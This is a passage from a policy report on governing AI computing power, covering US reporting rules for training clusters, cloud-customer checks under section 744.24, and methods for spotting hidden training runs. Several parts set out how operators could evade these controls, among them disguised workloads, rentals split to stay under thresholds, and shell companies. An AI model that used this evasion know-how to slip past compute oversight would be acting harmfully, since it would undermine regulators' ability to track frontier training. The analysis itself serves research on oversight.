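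Planned activities were the most useful part of the reports, but a company could still finish a large run before BIS heard of it. Suppose it decided on 20 April to train a model and began on 1 May. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster at the threshold would pass 10^26 operations around 30 May. The company's next report would be due on 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions would perhaps follow a month or more later. Even with earlier notice, BIS would have had no power under the rule to stop the run.

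The draft was also weaker on clusters than the order. It required notice when a company acquired, developed or came into possession of one, whereas the order also covered simply possessing one. BIS's questions had to cover training activities, security, ownership of the finished model, safety tests and other risks, but not a cluster's location or capacity, although the order required both. BIS could have added questions about them, but a future administration with less interest in hardware could have left them out.

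Its legal basis may explain some of this. In the Federal Register notice, BIS argues at length that the armed forces will need AI models, that it must therefore know how many companies have the hardware to develop them, and that unsafe models would be of little use for defence. This is an indirect justification for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a reluctant company could have contested it in court. A law written specifically to authorise such questions would be harder to challenge.

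The reporting burden looked small. BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The range of zero to 15 is strange, because BIS had already surveyed the likely companies. Perhaps the survey hadn't established how many the rule would affect, or BIS didn't want to publish the number.

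BIS never finished the rule. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other actions, and directed White House officials to review whatever agencies had done under them. This ended the order's instruction to collect reports but did not formally withdraw the proposed rule. Eight months later, the rule was still on a list of BIS regulations at the final stage, probably through inertia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's plans, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules, but covers only rules that affect trade. Whether the proposal was formally withdrawn or just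 abandoned, no American cluster owner has to file these reports.

### What existing registers measure

Most duties on data centres come from energy or security policy, and few of them measure computing power.

| Duty | Who is covered | What it collects | Computing power? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Owners of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Location and total capacity | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
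| EU data centre reporting | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Electricity, water, waste heat, server and storage capacity | Partly | In force since 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Sites of 1 megawatt, or 10 if they serve only their owner | Operators' details and serious cyber incidents | No | Introduced November 2025 |
| Chinese energy review | Building projects that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours a year | Planned energy use and efficiency | No | Rules revised in 2023 |
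| US survey of cryptocurrency miners | Selected mining companies | Electricity use and location | No | Abandoned in 2024 |

The European scheme is the closest to a working register. Operators report every year, and the threshold is low enough to cover a site with about 390 H100s. But the figure for server capacity doesn't separate advanced chips from ordinary processors, and the Commission publishes only totals. The law also exempts data centres used solely for defence or civil protection. Adding two questions to the form, on the number and model of AI chips, would turn the scheme into a basic compute register with little extra work for operators, who already know the answers.

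The British bill, as the government introduced it, covers a commercial data centre from 1 megawatt but an organisation's own data centre only from 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,800 H100s. The higher threshold makes sense for a law about keeping essential services running, since a failure at a private site hurts fewer outside customers. But private sites are also the hardest to observe, so a compute register would need a lower threshold for them, or at least the same one.

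The Chinese review happens before construction, when officials can still refuse the project. Five million kilowatt-hours a year is an average of about 570 kilowatts, so officials should notice any sizeable cluster in a new building. But the review concerns energy and would not by itself record who owns the chips installed there.

The American survey of cryptocurrency miners shows how easily a reporting duty can fail. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, obtained emergency approval to ask miners about their electricity use. Its questions were much less intrusive than BIS's, but a mining company and a Texas industry group sued. Within weeks the agency had dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

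American proposals to make chip owners report their chips have made no progress so far. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group in Washington, published a model law that would have required anyone who bought, sold or transported high-performance AI chips to report it to a new federal office. Mitt Romney's bill of that December would have put the duties on sellers instead. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so an American company could keep any number of chips in the United States without reporting them under it.

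### Finding sites that nobody reported

Officials can look for undeclared clusters by tracking chips or by searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer to start with the chips because few companies make them, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere. Under their simplest scheme, owners declare their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and security cameras then show whether any are removed. They would also monitor data centres, since uncounted chips still have to run somewhere.

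How hard a site is to hide depends mostly on its size. The sizes here are rough estimates, and a determined evader could hide a larger site than they suggest.

| Method | Smallest site it is likely to reveal | How an owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | One or two servers | Smuggled chips or front companies |
| Grid connections and electricity bills | A few megawatts | Private generators, or a factory's existing supply |
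| Satellite photographs | Tens of megawatts | Old industrial buildings or underground halls |
| Thermal images | Tens of megawatts | Releasing the heat into a river or over a wide area |
| Whistleblowers | Any size, but large sites more often | A small and loyal staff |

Checking sales records is the only method that works well for small clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers, which is too little for an electricity company to notice. But the chips appear in the seller's books if the sale was lawful. A registrar could compare those books with owners' reports and write to every buyer that received more chips than it declared.

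Grid records become useful for finding clusters that draw at least a few megawatts. One megawatt is the average use of about 800 American homes, and plenty of hospitals, cold stores and factories draw as much. Data centres tend to use power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from offices but not from every factory. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to worry about clusters of 5,000 H100s, which need 6.4 megawatts before cooling. Officials could ask electricity companies which customers use more than that, then rule out those with an obvious explanation. A cluster at the 2023 order's threshold needs about 128 megawatts, which usually requires a new substation or a private power plant, and either would leave permit records.

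Satellites are best at tracking large building projects. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of some very large data centres partly by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs. This method works because the companies do not try to hide what they are building.

Thermal images record heat, which is harder to conceal because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. But the thermal sensors on America's Landsat satellites can distinguish only patches about 100 metres across. A 1-megawatt site inside one patch adds an average of 100 watts per square metre. That is a tenth of strong midday sunlight, and a warm roof could easily mask it. A 128-megawatt site covering ten patches adds about 1,300 watts per square metre, which should stand out, especially at night. Some commercial satellites take much sharper thermal images, but an official still needs a reason to point one at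 a particular building.

A tip from an employee can supply that reason, and can also reveal what images can't, such as who owns the chips and what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, citing strong precedents. A large site employs hundreds of builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, but five people could run a 1-megawatt site. Rewards would help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large fraud cases. If the maximum fine were $10,000, as it is under the Defense Production Act, an engineer who risked their career to report a violation would receive at most $3,000 under the same formula.

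## Identifying the customers of cloud computing

A company that rents computing power owns no chips, so reports from chip owners don't cover it. The cloud provider knows who pays the bill but may not know who is behind the payer, and until recently American law gave it little reason to ask. The law also let foreign companies rent chips they were barred from buying.

### Renting what one cannot buy

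In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands. A customer who logs in to a distant server and gets back results receives none of these, provided they can't download the software.

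Identifying cloud customers had little to do with AI until October 2022, when BIS stopped sales of the best AI chips to China but did not restrict renting them. In 2024 Reuters found that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, had paid about $28,000 through an intermediary to use Nvidia A100s and H100s in Amazon's cloud. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would rent thirteen H100s for a month, far too few to train a leading model. But the case is evidence that hardly anyone was checking who rented the chips. *Weekly*, an article in a chip newsletter, points out that the arrangement came to light only because journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

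Chinese AI developers were renting on a much larger scale. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use its chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to this legal access.

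### What a provider would check

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a KYC scheme for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argue that renting out computing power allows finer control than selling chips. A chipmaker loses control of a chip once it ships, whereas a cloud provider can sell a fixed amount of computing power and cut the customer off at any time. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent a little computing power without letting it build a cluster.

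An invented customer shows how the checks might work. A company in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s for 90 days.

The provider first identifies the company from its registration papers, its address, and the bank account or card it will pay with. Payment details are useful because a bank has already checked the account holder. Internet addresses are much weaker evidence, since a customer can connect through a server in another country.

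Next, the provider looks for the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Rules of this kind often set the threshold at 25% of the shares. Suppose four holding companies each own 20% of the Singapore firm. None reaches 25%, but if one person in Shanghai controls all four, that person controls 80% of the firm. The provider will find this out only if it asks who controls the holding companies.

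The customer then states what the computing is for. A provider can't easily confirm the answer, but it can notice when the order doesn't match the stated purpose. For example, a company that plans to test a chatbot for a chain of shops has no obvious need for 2,000 chips on the fastest available network.

These questions take time, so most schemes reserve the closer ones for large customers. The provider can estimate the size of the largest possible training run from the order alone:

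2,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations

At 40% of peak speed, the total would be about 6 × 10^24. The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that providers already hold most of the non-confidential information they need to tell how much computing a customer has used. Egan and Heim want the threshold to change as AI develops, so that it still covers the most advanced projects without burdening everyone else.

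The provider keeps the information it has collected about its customers, because investigators may not suspect a customer until long after the rental ends. It also reports the largest or riskiest customers to the government. Banks' experience suggests limiting the number of these reports. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than officials could read closely. Cloud providers would file far fewer if the reporting threshold were high. For example, all the AI chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 could have supplied at most about 26,000 customers with 760 H100-equivalents each.

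Finally, the provider may have to refuse or suspend service. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues call this the enforcer role, and list it alongside securing systems, keeping records and verifying what customers do. A provider can suspend service quickly, but mistakes are expensive. If the Singapore company is honest, it may have lost days of a training run that costs about $13 million at $3 per chip-hour. A fair scheme would need a fast appeal process and a rule for who pays for a wrong decision.

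### The American proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make part of this compulsory. The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. The second, Executive Order 14110, added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

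The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent processing power, storage or networks and run their own software on them. American providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify the beneficial owners. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last active, and certify every year that their procedures complied. Their foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks.

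Because the first order was about hacking, the identity checks had no minimum amount of computing. A foreign student renting a single small server would have gone through them. In practice, many Americans would have too, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking. The AI part was narrower, requiring providers to report within fifteen days when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

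The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but the rule remains a proposal.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of the gap in a different way, with an interim final rule that added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Like other interim final rules, it took effect before the public had commented on it. It has been in force since 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

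The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Strictly, the rule still regulates the chips. A company needs a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go to a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but doesn't entirely overturn the 2009 position.

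The rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents H100s in a Virginia data centre, because "export", "re-export" and "in-country transfer" all describe chips that leave the United States or move around outside it. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify this kind of customer.

| | January 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including data-centre operators |
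| Which customers | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Amount of computing | Any, for identity checks | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Main duty | Identify, keep records and report | Obtain a licence |
| Status | Never finished | In force |

The duty depends on what a company knows when the chips move. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that ships 1,000 H100s to a new data centre in Jakarta can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule imposes a form of KYC on the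 whole supply chain, although the penalty is for moving chips without a licence.

The headquarters test depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, wherever the group's staff or servers are. It covers a Thai subsidiary of a Beijing company but would not cover the Beijing office of a French company. A company that really moved its headquarters from China to Singapore might also fall outside it. If Chinese investors held 40% of a Singapore company, they would turn up in the ownership checks, but a minority stake doesn't normally make an investor the parent. The operator would then have to judge whether the investors controlled the company in some other way.

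**Scale.** The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, whether they sit in one data centre or in several linked ones. It measures capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. Under a literal reading, a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the threshold, but one who rents 700 for three years does not. At 40% of peak speed, the first customer could perform about 6 × 10^21 operations and the second about 2.6 × 10^25. Egan and Heim's approach of counting what a customer uses would rank the second customer above the first.

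A data centre operator might import chips for a Japanese customer and rent them to a Chinese one two years later. Under American export law, a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country counts as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence even though the original sale was lawful. Companies also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts.

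**Existing services.** A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". The threat is about future supplies, perhaps because continuing an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use that BIS could call a violation. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments significant but contestable. Even so, an operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips has good reason to comply, though the threat is weaker for one that is content with the chips it has.

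Commercial recommender systems need no licence under this section, and some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can proceed until 21 December. BIS decides applications for everything else case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia, regardless of who the data centre's customers are.

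### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian data centre already has 1,000 H100s and rents 500 to each of two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent. Each subsidiary receives 500 × 15,800 = 7,900,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they receive 15,800,000, which is above it. Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on whether BIS counts the subsidiaries as one customer or two.

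The text is unclear on this point. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to providing significant computing power to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and in another to "companies". The word "aggregate" in the threshold could mean a total across customers or only a total across chips.

| How customers count | Total to compare with 12,000,000 TPP | Licence needed? |
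|---|---|---|
| All covered customers of the data centre together | 15,800,000 | Yes |
| Each corporate group separately | 15,800,000 | Yes |
| Each subsidiary separately | 7,900,000, twice | No |

The third reading is the hardest to defend, so a cautious operator would apply for a licence. The rule covers indirect access and computing provided "for" a company as well as "to" it, so if both subsidiaries are working on the parent's model, the parent is receiving computing from all 1,000 chips. This reading would also make the limit almost meaningless, because a company can set up another subsidiary in a few days.

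The choice between the first two readings matters more if the customers are unrelated. If two rival Chinese companies rented 500 H100s each, a licence would be needed only under the first reading. Morrison Foerster's summary applies the limit to access at a data centre by "companies", which favours that reading, but the firm also lists how to calculate the total among the issues that industry should raise in comments. Counting all covered customers together is simpler for operators, who don't have to work out which customers belong to the same group. But it is harsher on small customers, because a Chinese start-up that wanted ten chips could push a data centre over the limit.

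### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, including rented chips, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which already covers exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access roughly as using a controlled item over a network from a different location.

The department would still have to write rules before the Act banned any rental. Those rules could cover a Chinese customer using chips in a Virginia data centre, and a continuing service that doesn't involve moving any chips. They would also be easier to defend in court than a rule that restricts rentals by regulating chip shipments.

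An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending on 4 December. The bill will also lapse unless the Senate acts before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Negotiators did not include it among the three chip bills they put into the annual defence bill. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, has not become law either.

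### Resellers and shell companies

A cloud provider may know only the reseller that rents its servers, not the reseller's customers who use them. Shenzhen University's intermediary shows how easily this can happen. The 2024 proposal gave resellers the same duties as providers, and section 744.24 covers indirect access. Both depend on each company in the chain passing on accurate names. A provider could protect itself by treating a reseller's whole allocation as if one customer of concern were using it, unless the reseller identifies the users. This would give honest resellers a reason to identify them.

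Shell companies are harder to catch, because their papers may be genuine. A firm registered in Kuala Lumpur last month, with a local director and a local bank account, can pass every identity check. But computing power is so expensive that a customer's source of funds can be a clue. At $3 per chip-hour, 700 H100s cost about $18 million a year, and a company with no products and no known investors has no obvious source for that money. The provider can ask for audited accounts or proof of funding, as a bank would before making a loan of that size.

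To catch a buyer who splits an order among several providers, a central office would need reports on customers whose orders are well below the legal limit. With a reporting threshold of 100 H100s, a buyer seeking 7,000 would need more than 70 providers to avoid appearing in any report. But the government would then hold details on many more universities and start-ups.

### Small providers and confidential work

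KYC has fixed costs, such as trained staff, databases of company owners and legal advice, which burden small providers most. The 2024 proposal would have imposed these costs even on companies that rented out no AI chips. A capacity threshold largely avoids this. Under section 744.24, a data centre with 500 H100s that isn't linked to others can't exceed the limit, however many Chinese customers it has. Its chip suppliers may still ask about its customers, because the suppliers have to show that they checked.

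Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because several of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models. A start-up that tells Google or Microsoft what it plans to train is giving information to a competitor. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues answer that oversight can rely mainly on information providers already have, such as the amount of computing a customer uses. That protects the customer's data and code, but it doesn't cover a statement of intended use, which the provider wouldn't already have. Customers could send that statement directly to the government, which would tell the provider only whether it may go ahead.

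Foreign customers may trust the US government even less than they trust Google. Under the 2024 US proposal, an ordinary European company would have had to give its owners' names to an American provider, even if no one suspected it of wrongdoing. Section 744.24 is less intrusive for such a company, which mainly has to show that neither it nor its parent is headquartered in an embargoed country.

### Customers who go elsewhere

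A strong objection to the 2024 proposal was that rules for American providers alone would push customers towards foreign ones, since a company that disliked the checks could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a European or Asian provider. Section 744.24 largely removes this problem for data centres abroad, because the duty depends on which chips a provider uses, and American law covers nearly every advanced chip wherever it is. A provider that uses Huawei's chips can avoid the rule, but Huawei shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025.

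According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China, and one complaint was that this would "definitely hurt business". But share of revenue is a poor measure of access. A provider with 100,000 H100s that earned 49% of its revenue in China could be renting about 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, 64 times the amount that now requires a licence. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

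The first effects appeared within weeks. Nanos and colleagues describe suppliers and investors as pulling back from anything connected with China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 480,000 H100s for a year. But some of the delayed contracts may resume once BIS grants licences, and customers who cancelled may not have given up on the computing.

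SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models inside China and run them in foreign data centres. The rule limits this too, since it counts capacity whether the chips train models or run them. A developer could still spread its queries over many unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, because copies of a finished model can work separately, unlike the chips in a training run.

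Training inside China would also remove the advantage that Egan and Heim saw in rentals. A provider in Malaysia can measure how much computing a Chinese company uses to train a model and can suspend its account, but no American rule lets anyone abroad do the same when the company trains at home on Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. BIS could preserve some of that visibility by licensing certain rentals on condition that the provider reports on them. It has not yet shown how often it will approve rentals, or on what terms.

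## Watching for abnormal use of computing power

A cloud provider that checks identities knows who is renting its chips, and a government with a registry knows who owns them, but neither knows what the chips are being used for. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check companies' figures for training compute. Most methods that might provide one are still experiments or proposals.

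### What would count as abnormal

"Abnormal" use could mean use that exceeds or differs from what the customer declared. For example, a company might book 5,000 chips to run a chatbot but train a model on them, or a developer might expand a training run well past the size it gave the regulator. This definition is the easiest to apply, but it requires a declaration to compare with.

"Abnormal" could also mean unlike the customer's own past use. If a retailer has rented 50 chips for two years and suddenly takes 5,000, the provider has good reason to ask why. But successful AI companies also increase their use in sudden jumps, and a new customer has no past use to compare against.

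Regulators will often care most about large training runs that nobody reported. The biggest customers of the large cloud companies train models all the time, so detecting a training run is not enough to show that something is wrong. Officials must compare the runs a monitor detects with those that developers have reported.

### How much a customer has used

The basic estimate is:

amount used = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

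Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For 5,000 H100s running at 40% for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, the total is:

5,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 operations

That is just above the European threshold of 10^25. The provider knows the number of chips, their model and the rental period from its bill, which would show 7.2 million chip-hours. It has to infer the utilisation. At 35% the total would be 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^25. The provider must also infer the number format, because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate. The bill doesn't show whether all the work went into one model. If the customer trained three models of equal size, each took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold.

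The bill does put an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done, though. Even at full 8-bit speed, a customer needs about 970 H100s to reach 10^25 operations in 60 days, so the provider can ignore anyone renting fewer, unless they are also renting elsewhere.

Ansari rates billing records as ready to use now. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for warnings at set fractions of a threshold, so that a provider would notice a growing run before it crossed the threshold.

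### How training differs from inference

When a model answers a query, which is called inference, the chips pass data forward through its layers. In training they do the same with example text, then work backwards to find how each number in the model should change, and update the numbers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the work of the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computing as inference on the same amount of text.

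When a large cluster trains a model, the chips have to combine their results before each update. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they alternate between working hard and slowing down to exchange data, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Since the chips do this in step, the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with them. Inference usually has no such rhythm because queries arrive at irregular times.

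| Signal | Who can read it | What it reveals about training and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The cloud provider, from its bills | The largest run possible, but not the kind of work |
| Power draw | The building's operator, or an inspector with a meter | A regular rhythm in training and an irregular one in inference |
| Network traffic between chips | Whoever runs the network | Large, repeated exchanges in training, and mostly smaller flows in inference |
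| Chip telemetry (readings such as temperature, memory use and power) | Whoever controls the server's software | Patterns that a classifier can learn to tell apart |
| On-chip metering | Nobody yet, in a secure form | The number of operations, and possibly which model they went into |

A regulator could also restrict the traffic instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow one to everything outside. The slow connection could carry the text of queries and answers but not the updates chips exchange in training, so the group could run a model but not efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check that the limits stay in place.

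### Experiments with classifiers

Classifiers were already good at recognising training when nobody was hiding it. Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten model designs on data from a research cluster. Experiments in 2026 also included operators who try to disguise training as something else.

Rahman and Tajdari took nine telemetry readings a second apart on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training samples as training.

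They also tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family out of the classifier's examples and then tested the classifier on that family. Its accuracy averaged 95%, or 92% when they included disguises built with inside knowledge of an earlier version. Against the hardest disguise, detection fell to 43%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which was easier to detect because communication between the chips provided extra clues.

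These results depend on genuine readings. A cloud provider can collect readings from its own machines, but a company that owns its chips controls the reporting software and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such owners would require chips with tamper-resistant readings and a secure channel to the inspector. For cases where nobody trusts the server or the chip, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores having an inspector measure timing and memory delays, which shift when a chip is busy with other work.

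A sensor outside the chip avoids much of the problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test in which a current probe was clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

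All these classifiers need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses examples only of the work an operator has declared, in this case inference and idling, and flags anything that looks different. This comes closest to the first meaning of abnormal. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

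That rate is low for one chip, but 5,000 chips would produce about 570 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause and random errors mostly should not. The method also needs a reference recording that covers all the declared work and contains no training. Leaving out some of the declared work is usually obvious, because the monitor then raises constant alarms. But if the recording includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to control what runs during the recording, and test the monitor afterwards with training they have started themselves.

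A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rhythm of training runs in simulated power data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second, so an ordinary meter that records use every half-hour would be too slow.

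A 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods, allowing one false alarm per thousand site-days. They still caught at least 87% of training runs under the most effective disguise. In small tests, that disguise also made the operator use at least 93% more computing to train an equally good model. But some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm, and so does the chips' own power management. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand for the grid could also blur the signal, so the inspector may need a meter closer to the chips.

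None of these tests used a real cluster of thousands of chips. The largest machines had eight chips, and the building-level results come entirely from a model. The tests are good evidence that training is recognisable, but weaker evidence that a regulator could recognise it in a working data centre run by a hostile government.

### Measuring the amount

Recognising training doesn't show how much of it took place, and power readings are a poor measure of the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the declared capacity, so the record set no effective limit. A schedule designed to hide work concealed at least 41%. If 5,000 H100s behaved the same way, 41% of their full capacity over 60 days would be about 1.05 × 10^25 operations,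 enough for an unreported training run above the European threshold. The gap shrinks to about 6% under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults and tuning programs. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, the user can reset them, which a secure meter must not allow. Ansari compares three designs:

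- Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but offers the least protection against a dishonest owner.
- Thousands of small security blocks could be scattered across the chip, each able to stop part of it from working. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be physically exposed.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case could watch everything going into and out of the chip. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has yet established how much it would slow the chip down.

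Adding up the counts is hard because thousands of chips contribute to one model and pass partial results to each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a "receipt" to every result that records how much computing went into it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up without counting anything twice. The log would also have to cover data from outside the cluster, or computing done elsewhere would go uncounted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log for a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

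Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies started now, the meters would become common sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Shavit's snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed recording small pieces of evidence during training and checking them later. Each chip in a cluster holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, firmware on the chip would copy those weights to storage that the owner controls and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The chip would keep the hash where the owner couldn't change it.

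The developer would also keep a transcript of its training, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at intermediate stages. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could ask for the matching weights and the transcript of the training that produced them. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would repeat only parts and check that the results were close enough. The transcript would then show how much computing the run took and what data it used. Faking a transcript that led to exactly the same weights should be very hard, though Shavit treats this as plausible but unproven.

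Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them to perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. At full speed, this takes about 3,900 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, and the number of chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding some is:

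log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.037) ≈ 62 chips a month

That is about 750 a year, close to the 771 that Shavit calculates for a slightly smaller run. A run that used the chips less efficiently would need more of them and be easier to catch. But the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots from the first half look the same as those of a permitted run.

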